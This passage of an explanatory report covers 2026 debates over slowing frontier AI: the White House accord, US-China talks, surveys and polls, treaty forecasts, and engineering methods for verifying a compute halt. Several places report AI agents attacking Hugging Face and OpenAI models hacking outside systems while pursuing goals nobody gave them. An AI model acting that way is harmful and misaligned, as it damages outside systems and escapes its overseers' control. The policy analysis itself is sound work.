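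Outsiders raised two main objections. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that the necessary cooperation was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. She suggested that governments hold AI companies accountable for the risks they create and limit their data centres' access to electricity and water, steps a country could take without anyone else's consent. The second objection concerned antitrust law. Amodei wanted the government's help because competitors who agree to slow down together may break that law. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a small group of American companies shouldn't write the rules for such an important technology "behind an antitrust waiver".

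### The White House

Trump rejected the idea within two days. He told reporters at his golf resort in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins, and he called people who wanted a slowdown a negative force (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). In a harsher reply, he attacked what he called a "sick conspiracy" against AI (CNA, *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount*, 2026). On 26 September he said that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and compared the fears to what he calls the climate change hoax (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

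In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) described Congress in mid-September as divided and inactive. Garekar thought that neither a significant safety law nor global cooperation was likely before a major incident, which evidently meant something worse than the attack on Hugging Face.

On 29 September the heads of the leading AI companies met Trump and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is now his preferred name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The one-page accord describes four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding", but *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026)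 points out that it creates no legally binding rules.

Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only a start. David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president. The accord vaguely mentions future laws or regulations, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force. If officials come to share Sacks's satisfaction, the accord could make a law less likely, because they can say the companies have already dealt with the problem.

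The administration can act against a particular model. *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026), a post on a Dutch business blog, mentions that the US government had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 pulled in June. Vonk was writing with its successor, Fable 5.1, by 12 September, so the government's action did not delay Anthropic for long.

### China and the United Nations

Trump's main reason for refusing to slow down is that America leads China "by a lot" and should keep its lead. Amodei accepts part of this argument. He wants the United States to keep its chip export controls while it seeks an agreement, and he thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

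Whether that is enough depends heavily on how hard alignment is. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. The United States could slow down alone for one year and stay ahead, but a ten-year slowdown would require China to take part. People who think alignment is very hard therefore need an agreement that includes China, which is the hardest kind to get.

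The project now recommends that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China proved determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. No government has adopted anything like this.

At the United Nations, many governments asked for restraint. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), a statement from the campaign group that organised the 2023 pause letter, describes the opening week of the General Assembly in September. A UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging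 Face, briefed the Security Council and asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

None of these appeals could bind the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Trump told the same assembly that he would encourage the technology, not rein it in (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). Two days later he received China's president, Xi Jinping, in Washington.

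The leaders of the US and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House didn't say what would count as an incident. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Shortly after the visit, Trump said he would rather not cooperate with China on AI because a leading country doesn't open its work to its rival.

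On November 20, a day after meeting Xi again in Shenzhen, Trump said that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and he remarked of superintelligence that "it may be too super". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that both sides wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, found little more detail in China's short record of the meeting. Nobody has described the guardrails, so the promise doesn't limit anything yet. Still, Trump had spent September calling these fears a hoax and now publicly shared a little of them, which suggests that estimates of what is politically possible should allow for a wide range of outcomes.

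China's position is also less fixed than American politicians tend to assume. A few days before Trump's remark, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay warning of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the essay didn't call for slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

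Chinese companies are talking openly about AI that improves itself. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies expect human-level AI but haven't thought as seriously about superintelligence. In the earlier example of two countries deciding whether to rush, holding back made sense only if both believed the danger was large. The *Qiushi* essay makes it more likely that some Chinese officials believe this, but the companies' statements are a reason to doubt that the belief has spread far.

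### What had changed by December

Outside evaluation is the most concrete result of the September essay. In October Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI reached agreements with METR and three other organisations that also let it ask them to delay publication. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution had warned that such arrangements would be "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies made their commitments firm and public. Evaluators could tell governments and rival companies whether a company had slowed down as promised, but they don't slow AI by themselves.

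Proposals for a law had become more detailed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlined a federal bill with compulsory risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and further powers to control the pace of frontier development. The speed limit would make a company wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. The government could also block a model's release, or even its training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

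In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to go further than a federal law, and that obeying the law shouldn't protect a company from being sued. Amodei backs three existing bills by name, all meant to restrain China. For limits on American companies, he was still offering what he called an early outline.

Amodei repeated in the same essay that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable". He said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. That promise depends on the company's own judgment of whether AI can be built safely, though.

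| Measure | Who has agreed to it | Does it bind anyone? | Effect on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | No, it is voluntary | None directly |
| White House accord | Six companies | Only "morally" | None directly |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Both governments | No limits announced | None |
| UN declaration on human control | 22 countries | Not the US or Chinese labs | None |
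| 14-day waiting period | Anthropic, as an experiment | No | About 2 to 4 weeks if Anthropic keeps it up |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Nobody yet | It would bind American companies | About 2 to 5 months |

The estimates in the last two rows come from Lifland's model of how AI takes over AI research. The smaller figure in each row is how much later AI can do all of this research, and the larger is how much later it can do nearly all white-collar work. Anthropic also postponed the main training run of a new model by six weeks. Lifland calculates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's other research continued, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect.

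Product releases did not visibly slow. Zvi (2026) recounts in *AI #195* that by 19 November, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller sibling, and Google had new models too. Anthropic's shares were due to start trading that day. Releases are an imperfect measure, because a company might sell finished models while developing the next ones more slowly. But Zvi also judged that capabilities were advancing "scary fast", and that AI able to do all remote work might arrive within a year if nobody slowed down.

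Small delays can still be worth having. In the earlier example of a field with 600 alignment researchers, two more weeks add 23 person-years of research. But if alignment requires several long steps in sequence, almost nothing in the 2026 record helps.

### Incidents, company interest or advocacy?

The shift in September supports moving people into advocacy only if advocates helped cause it. If accidents caused it, leaders might have said the same things without any campaigning. If the companies acted out of self-interest, their support could vanish once slowing down became expensive.

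The timing suggests that the incidents, together with the sudden acceleration in AI research, explain the shift towards slowing AI. Amodei gives these as his reasons, and his earlier writing fits that account. In June, before the disclosures began, he was already complaining in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions moved too slowly for AI, but he asked for testing rules. By September he wanted development itself to slow. The UN's scientific panel also pointed to the attack on Hugging Face.

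Events inside OpenAI support the same explanation. Basu cites a New York Times report that executives there dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. People with good access made the argument early but failed to persuade the executives. After the attacks, the company's chief executive called for slower progress.

Company interest explains the content of the proposals better than their timing. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, so a slower race would suit it. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Musk had a reason to be agreeable, because Anthropic rents a lot of data centre capacity from him. The measures the companies have adopted also cost little compared with what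 they have at stake. Basu reports that Anthropic's prospectus described a path to a value of more than $2 trillion, while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Still, self-interest doesn't easily explain why OpenAI, which was behind, supported the leader's plan. Altman also said OpenAI would postpone its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. Companies also wanted money and good publicity in 2024, but they didn't ask for a slowdown then. Most likely, the incidents made executives willing to call for a slowdown, but commercial interest limited what they would do about it.

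There is some evidence that advocacy had an effect, nearly all of it concerning people inside the labs. Coxon resigned three days before the essay appeared. Berkowitz thought the essay wasn't necessarily a direct response, and a plan that gives outsiders desks and company laptops probably took longer than three days to prepare. But the outrage that followed Coxon's resignation may have made it harder for Altman and the others to ignore Amodei's proposal. The slogan "pacing the frontier" also seems to have come from employees. Amodei links the phrase to a website of that name, and Mowshowitz uses the same words to link to his article on the open letter from lab staff.

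Outside campaigners have a weaker claim to have persuaded Amodei. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he complained that some of the least sensible voices dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024, that they demanded extreme actions without the evidence to justify them, and that a backlash was inevitable. If he is right, some early advocacy did harm. But he isn't a neutral judge, since those campaigners wanted to stop his company's work, and people often underrate the influence of arguments they have resisted for years.

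Campaigners may have mattered in a way his account would miss. When the agents attacked Hugging Face, journalists and officials already had an explanation of why an AI system might pursue a goal nobody gave it, and a list of policies to consider. Without that preparation, they might have treated the attack as an ordinary security breach. Coxon had also spoken to Nate Soares of MIRI before resigning, though he ignored the advice. If incidents make advocacy more effective in this way, advocates achieve little in quiet years and much more after an accident, so the record from 2023 to 2025 understates what they could achieve now.

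Technical investigators also deserve some of the credit. Much of what Amodei wrote about the swarm's behaviour drew on METR's investigation of the attack. Someone who wants the next incident to have a political effect might therefore do more good by learning to investigate AI systems than by campaigning.

The case for advocacy depends heavily on results that haven't arrived yet, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. If 300 people spent three years campaigning for slower AI, they would use 900 person-years that could have gone to alignment research. For a field of 600 alignment researchers to make up that work, the campaigners would have to delay dangerous AI by a year and a half. Anthropic's 14-day wait provides at most two to four weeks of delay, even if campaigners caused all of it.

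Campaigners would also break even if they had made a ten-year slowdown 15 percentage points more likely. That is a large increase, since Plan A gives something like such a slowdown only a 5–20% chance in total. But many campaigners would have made poor alignment researchers. If they would have done a tenth as much research as the average person in the field, an increase of 1.5 points would be enough, and the events of 2026 make an increase of that size much easier to believe than it was a year earlier.

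## Surveys, forecasts and message experiments

MIRI and ControlAI are well known partly because they made unusual choices, so their histories don't show what most pessimists conclude. A better test would be to ask many people both how hard alignment is and where the next researcher or dollar should go. Several surveys come close to this.

### What researchers and leaders think

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the answers of about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through LessWrong. They most often answered "somewhat disagree" to the claim that research was on track to solve alignment in time. Roughly two-thirds supported pausing or slowing AI development.

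The totals from the two results can't establish that researchers want a slowdown because they doubt their own field. Suppose 80% doubted alignment was on track and 67% wanted a slowdown. Between 59% and 84% of the doubters could then have wanted one. At 59%, every optimist would also have wanted a slowdown, making support higher among optimists than doubters, while at 84% no optimist would have wanted one. The raw answers are public, so anyone can check which figure is closer. Even a strong link wouldn't show where researchers think effort should go, since a researcher can want AI slowed and still think her own time is best spent on interpretability.

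*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that those who opposed building general AI had more doubts about controlling AI. Participants rated the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average rating was 3.4 among people who wanted general AI soon and 1.8 among people who thought nobody should ever build it. But an AI that resists being switched off is only one part of the alignment problem, and people can oppose general AI without wanting researchers to move into politics.

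The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI questioned a much broader group, 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. More than half rated alignment harder than other problems in AI, but they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on at the time.

People who agree about a danger can also disagree about what to do. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, held in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the group disagreed about how to govern it. In interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), safety researchers' common criticisms of their movement included both that it had ignored policy in the past and that it had campaigned for an unhelpful pause.

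*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* asks most directly where extra effort is needed. The 59 respondents, surveyed in February 2026, were due to attend a summit on existential risk. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses power before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. They could also choose up to three of 14 sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and US-China relations ranked highest. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by 15%, or about nine people.

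Pessimism about alignment may not be the reason for this apparently strong support for moving effort to governance. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), the same leaders gave an average of +0.78 to work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, and −0.14 to work on preventing takeover by misaligned AI. Someone who worries mainly about dictators has good reason to prefer policy to alignment research even if alignment is easy. Technical research may also have ranked low because it already gets so much of the money.

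Readers questioned whether the survey's participants were representative. One thought the summit's attendees represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety, and that the organisers had encouraged them to read memos about human takeover beforehand. The survey's author replied that many had probably answered before reading much. Another reader listed five groups that might be missing, including people close to MIRI and to PauseAI, though an attendee thought about half were decently represented. Including more people close to MIRI and PauseAI would probably have raised both the estimates of risk and the support for advocacy, while including more academics might have lowered both, so the choice of guests could hide a link between pessimism and support for governance.

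Researchers know much less about expert opinion in China, which would have to join any halt for it to last. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying experts in both countries about the risks they see and the remedies they find promising. The paper predicts many contradictory answers and no clear majority, but also some unexpected common ground.

### What the public says it wants

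Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and most already thought so before the alarming events of summer 2026. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, a survey from February 2026, found that 63% held this view, while 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it too slow. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% held it in a poll of 2,140 adults in late September, after the attack on Hugging Face and the lab leaders' call for a slowdown.

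The two polls used different wording, and 16% of Pew's respondents weren't sure, so some change could have gone unnoticed. But if the incidents had transformed public opinion, the figures would probably be further apart. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a YouGov poll from August 2023 in which 72% of voters already preferred slowing AI down. Governments did little in response over the next three years. Most of the public may therefore already agree with the campaigners who hope that another accident will win it over.

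CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, on a poll from September 2026, reports that Americans want AI to slow down but not stop. Support for a ban also depends heavily on the alternative. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June 2026 survey that made 1,007 likely voters choose between pairs of policies. One option, a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, beat no regulation by 63% to 17% but lost to compulsory safety standards by 21% to 66%.

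Two other polls asked about restrictions without offering standards as an alternative. Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports a 2025 poll of American adults. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a poll of 1,000 registered voters that the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette conducted in late September 2026. The firm defined superintelligence as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything.

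| Question | Share favouring the restriction | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Should companies hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control? | 82% | AI Policy Institute |
| Should there be an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe? | 64% | Future of Life Institute |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation? | 63% | AI Policy Institute |
| Do you oppose companies building superintelligence? | 58% | Mousicos |
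| The same temporary ban, or compulsory safety standards? | 21% | AI Policy Institute |

The 82% figure is the weakest evidence of support for a halt, because hardly anyone would argue that companies should build things they can't control. The 21% is more informative, since a government would probably offer standards instead of a ban. But this comparison isn't quite fair to a pessimist. The survey described the standards as including guardrails that stop AI from evading human control, and she thinks these are standards that nobody knows how to meet. It is unknown how many voters would choose the ban if they shared her doubts.

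Who runs a poll and how it recruits respondents also matter. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, and the AI Policy Institute recruited its respondents from online panels that anyone can join. Labow's poll used a panel recruited by random sampling, so it is a better guide to the whole population, but Labow reports no question about a pause or a ban.

Few of these questions mention the downsides of a restriction. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* did offer a trade-off in August 2026, and 59% wanted strict regulation because of the risks, while 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, add that about eight in ten adults in the late-September poll considered it highly important to keep AI under human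 control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, which is Trump's main reason for refusing to slow down. But people can call things important without giving anything up, and nobody asked whether they would accept the slower medical progress and lower share prices that a ten-year halt might bring.

### What voters did

Another poll in Public Citizen's memo found that 76% of voters preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI "because the risks it poses are so large". The question includes an argument for regulation, so the result probably overstates the effect on votes.

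In the congressional elections of November 2026, AI came last among the issues driving people's votes, at 1%, according to the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, quoted in Mills (2026), *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. Knox (2026), *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, reports that voters' main concern was the economy.

Opponents of building data centres, however, won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, with little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that opposition to data centres also helped decide some important races, while well-funded groups that favour faster AI development struggled to turn their money into victories. This could be consistent with Buchanan's 1%, because an issue can swing a close race without being many people's main reason for voting, and some voters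 may have thought of data centres as a question of electricity bills.

These votes are better evidence than any poll that people will accept economic losses, because a town that rejects a data centre may lose construction work and tax revenue. But the voters complained mostly about electricity, water, the environment and jobs. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called the buildings "soulless" and asked why anyone needed more of them. A developer rejected in one county can also try another, so even 40 victories may do little to slow frontier AI.

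Buchanan's respondents said Democrats should crack down on AI companies, as well as on health insurers and drug companies. A politician would therefore probably lose few votes by restricting AI, but would also lose few by doing nothing. This suggests that someone moving into advocacy may achieve more by getting officials to act on a concern most voters already have than by convincing more people that AI is dangerous.

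### Forecasts of a treaty

Forecasting sites ask people to put probabilities on future events and score their accuracy. In June 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, one of the largest sites, gave a 5% chance that the US and China would sign a treaty limiting general AI before 2030. A broader Metaculus question, *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*, covers any treaty that "controls or monitors AI development", which could be much weaker than a halt. In October 2024, forecasters put the probability at 20% for 2030 and 30% for 2035. By August 2025, those figures had fallen to 16% and 25%, according to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*.

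| Event | Date of forecast | Chance | Number of forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and China join any treaty that controls or monitors AI, by 2030 | October 2024 | 20% | Not shown |
| The same | August 2025 | 16% | 140 |
| US and China sign a treaty limiting general AI, before 2030 | June 2026 | 5% | 29 |
| International pause on large training runs in effect on 1 January 2028 | February 2025 | 5% | Not shown |

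The last row comes from a play-money market, where traders risk only their reputations. It was listed beside *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*. All of these forecasts predate September 2026, so they aren't current odds and don't reflect the lab leaders' call for a slowdown or Trump's rejection of it.

Forecasts are also less reliable when few people contribute. When the treaty question stood at 16% for 2030 with 140 forecasters, an almost identical version with only two forecasters stood at 26%. Even with 29 people, a few enthusiasts or sceptics could noticeably move the result.

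The forecasts are compatible with the polls. Most Americans wanted slower AI in 2023 and got no such policy, so a forecaster could believe the polls and still doubt that a treaty would follow. A signed treaty might also collapse. If the treaty that forecasters gave a 5% chance had an even chance of lasting long enough to matter, the chance of a lasting halt by this route would be 2.5%, close to the invented 2% in the report's first example.

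Neither number measures how much one more campaigner adds. In the earlier calculation, 300 campaigners might justify three years' work by making a ten-year slowdown 1.5 percentage points more likely. Forecasts are far too imprecise to detect a change that small. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025) mentions a 2023 survey in which different wording changed people's estimates of the chance of human extinction by a factor of 750,000. Treaties are easier to think about than extinction, and experienced forecasters are probably more consistent than the people surveyed, but an error of 1.5 points would still be normal.

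Forecasters could instead estimate the chance of a treaty both if advocacy funding doubles and if it doesn't. That would be closer to what a donor needs to know, but it could still mislead her, because funding is most likely to double in futures where an accident has already made a treaty more likely.

### Do messages about AI risk change minds?

An experiment can isolate the effect of a message by randomly assigning who receives it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) had no random assignment. It surveyed the audience before and after a book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026, asking how large the risk was, how confident they felt about it and how high a priority it should be. The attendees had all chosen to come, and all of them heard the talk, so there was no comparison group. Any change in their answers might have faded within days, and people who attend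 science talks may respond differently from people who don't.

In experiments for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed 10,800 people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, as a source of immediate harms or as beneficial. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This counts against the common objection that warning about extinction distracts people from those harms. But participants remained much more worried about the immediate harms, and concern that people report in a survey may not last or lead them to act.

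A randomised experiment on a different subject suggests that safeguards might move people further. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers and members of the public imagined working for a company and coming to believe that its largest model had conscious experiences. The project had safeguards in some versions of the scenario but not in others. Judging by the study's test statistics, this difference accounted for about 12% of the variation in support for the project, while whether someone was a researcher or a member of the public accounted for about 1%.

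The experiment was about the welfare of AI systems, not the danger from them, but its result resembles the AI Policy Institute's. People accept powerful AI much more readily when they hear that it comes with safeguards. The pessimists' central claim is that adequate safeguards don't exist, so a message that got this across might raise support for a ban well above 21%. Or it might only make people want stricter standards.

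None of these studies measures an outcome that matters directly to policy, such as whether a legislator backs a bill or whether people keep their new view once a restriction starts to cost them money. Campaigners could test some of this during their normal work. A group with 400 lawmakers still to brief, roughly as many as ControlAI has already seen, could randomly choose 200 to brief first. Before briefing the rest, it could compare how many in each half had publicly backed its campaign. If briefings raised support from 10% to 20%, a trial of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Backing a campaign is a much weaker commitment than voting for a treaty, but the trial would directly estimate how much another briefing increases support.

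## Engineering studies: checking that a halt is kept

A legislator who backs a halt will have to explain how the United States would know that China had stopped too. A country that holds back alone could fall behind. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that governments may therefore refuse to limit their own AI unless they can check that their rivals are doing the same. People in the field call this verification, and much of it is engineering.

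As an invented example, suppose the United States and China have a 5% chance of both coming to want a halt, and a 40% chance of then having an adequate way to check on each other. The chance of a halt is 2%. Engineers who raised the 40% to 60% would bring it to 3%. Campaigners would have to raise the 5% to 7.5% to have the same effect. So a technical researcher who decides that a halt is the best hope may still do the most good as an engineer. The field is also young. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May of over 100 researchers and engineers who study how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems.

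### A training limit in numbers

The draft agreement by MIRI's Scher and colleagues would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations (simple calculations such as multiplications). They measure hardware in units of one H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, and assume that each H100 does about 10^15 useful operations a second. Ten thousand H100s would therefore reach the limit in 10^24 ÷ (10^4 × 10^15) = 10^5 seconds, or a little over a day.

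The table repeats this for other numbers of chips. It includes the draft's lower limit of 10^22, above which developers would have to report a run in advance, and 10^27, above which two other proposals would ban runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares these proposals, one of which is by ControlAI's Andrea Miotti and his co-authors.

| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10^22 | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^27 |
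|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 4 months | 320 years |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 2,000 years |

To enforce a limit of 10^24, Scher and colleagues would monitor every cluster of more than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists own that many, and a cluster that size would have to run for two years to exceed the limit. If the limit were 10^27, inspectors could ignore clusters a thousand times larger. That agreement would be far easier to enforce, but it would allow much more capable models.

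Countries would have 120 days to declare their clusters and bring them into monitored buildings. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer would hand over its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The inspectors would allow only techniques on an approved list, so an unfamiliar technique would suggest somebody had been doing banned research.

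Monitoring can only give a warning. A government that expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass 10^24 operations the same afternoon. Scher and colleagues set that limit below the level at which they expect AI to be dangerous, partly as a buffer against better algorithms. The buffer would also give other countries time to respond. If a dangerous model took 10^27 operations, for example, the data centre would need about four months to train one. The draft lists sanctions first, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on the hardware, but better sensors won't help much if nobody believes those threats.

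### Finding the chips

New chips are the easy part to monitor because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and ASML alone makes the best lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, or halt production if they couldn't. China's growing chip industry complicates this, but Scher and colleagues still consider monitoring production quite feasible.

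Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million, or about 5%, unaccounted for. This is over three times the share that *AI 2040* predicts would escape a count. But Epoch AI used public information, and governments could also demand sales records and send inspectors. Smuggling makes tracing chips harder. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025.

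Satellites can find large data centres from their cooling equipment. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a program examining satellite images recognised every data centre drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones. Smaller sites look much like other commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten couldn't rule out a government hiding a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They add that the 10,000 figure rests on a single public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

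Satellites can reliably spot a site with 10,000 chips, but the draft would monitor as few as 16. How much this gap matters depends on how much computation a dangerous model requires, which nobody knows. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could exceed the 10^24 limit in just over a day, but would need three years to reach 10^27.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a check that could help to establish where a chip is, in which trusted servers send the chip a message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. The paper classes this method as novel, whereas physical inspection is established but invasive. The check doesn't show what a chip is doing, and owners of existing chips could decline to install the software. The method has a political advantage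 because the United States already wants to know whether exported chips end up in China. A government that opposes any slowdown might therefore pay to develop a tool that would later be needed to verify a halt.

### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to distinguish training a model from inference, which is running a finished one. One simple approach is to connect the chips with slow cables. Training with 2025 methods requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so slow cables allow only inference. But companies keep publishing ways to train over slower connections, so this may not work for long.

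Electricity use can also help reveal undeclared work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded its current for 23.4 hours. He fitted a detector only to work the operator had declared, such as answering queries or standing idle, and had it flag anything that looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of training he had hidden among the declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

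This is impressive for a detector built without any examples of training. But Kimpson used one chip and a small model, and didn't test the detector against an operator who adapts to it. At his false alarm rate, 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips. The detector also depends on an accurate recording of permitted work. An incomplete recording tends to cause constant alarms, which inspectors would notice, but a corrupted one can make the detector miss training without inspectors noticing. Inspectors can expose some of these failures by running a known training job as a test.

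A meter for a whole building would be less intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models such a meter and concludes that it could detect training in which all the chips work in step, and that hiding such training would be expensive. But other work with a similar rhythm would also set the meter off, because it detects a regular rhythm in power use.

Chips could also keep their own records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a design that seals a second processor in a case with the AI chip. The second processor counts the operations in a training run and erases its secret keys if someone tries to open the case. Other designs would let a chip work only while its owner holds a valid licence. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues thought versions secure enough for rival governments were two to five years away, and they knew of no significant recent progress.

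An early halt would have to make do with existing hardware. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper on the website of MIRI's governance team, proposes a system that engineers could fit to current data centres quickly. It builds on a method by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. In outline:

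1. Devices on every cable into and out of a cluster compute a short fingerprint of all the data that passes.
2. The operator keeps the data, so the inspectors don't yet learn any secrets.
3. The inspectors later pick pieces at random, and the operator has to produce them. Altered data would no longer match the fingerprint.
4. A secure facility repeats that piece of work on several kinds of computer and reports only what both sides agreed to disclose.

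The inspectors wouldn't have to repeat much of the work. In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, a run of 10^24 operations takes up about 0.3% of a year. If checking a falsely declared piece of work always exposed it, about 930 random checks spread over the year would give a 95% chance of catching the run.

Cankaya and colleagues don't address which work an agreement should allow, or whether the declared work complies with it. Their system is also at an early stage. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports growing interest in small demonstrations with off-the-shelf parts. Equipment that would satisfy the Chinese and American militaries would need far more development than these demonstrations.

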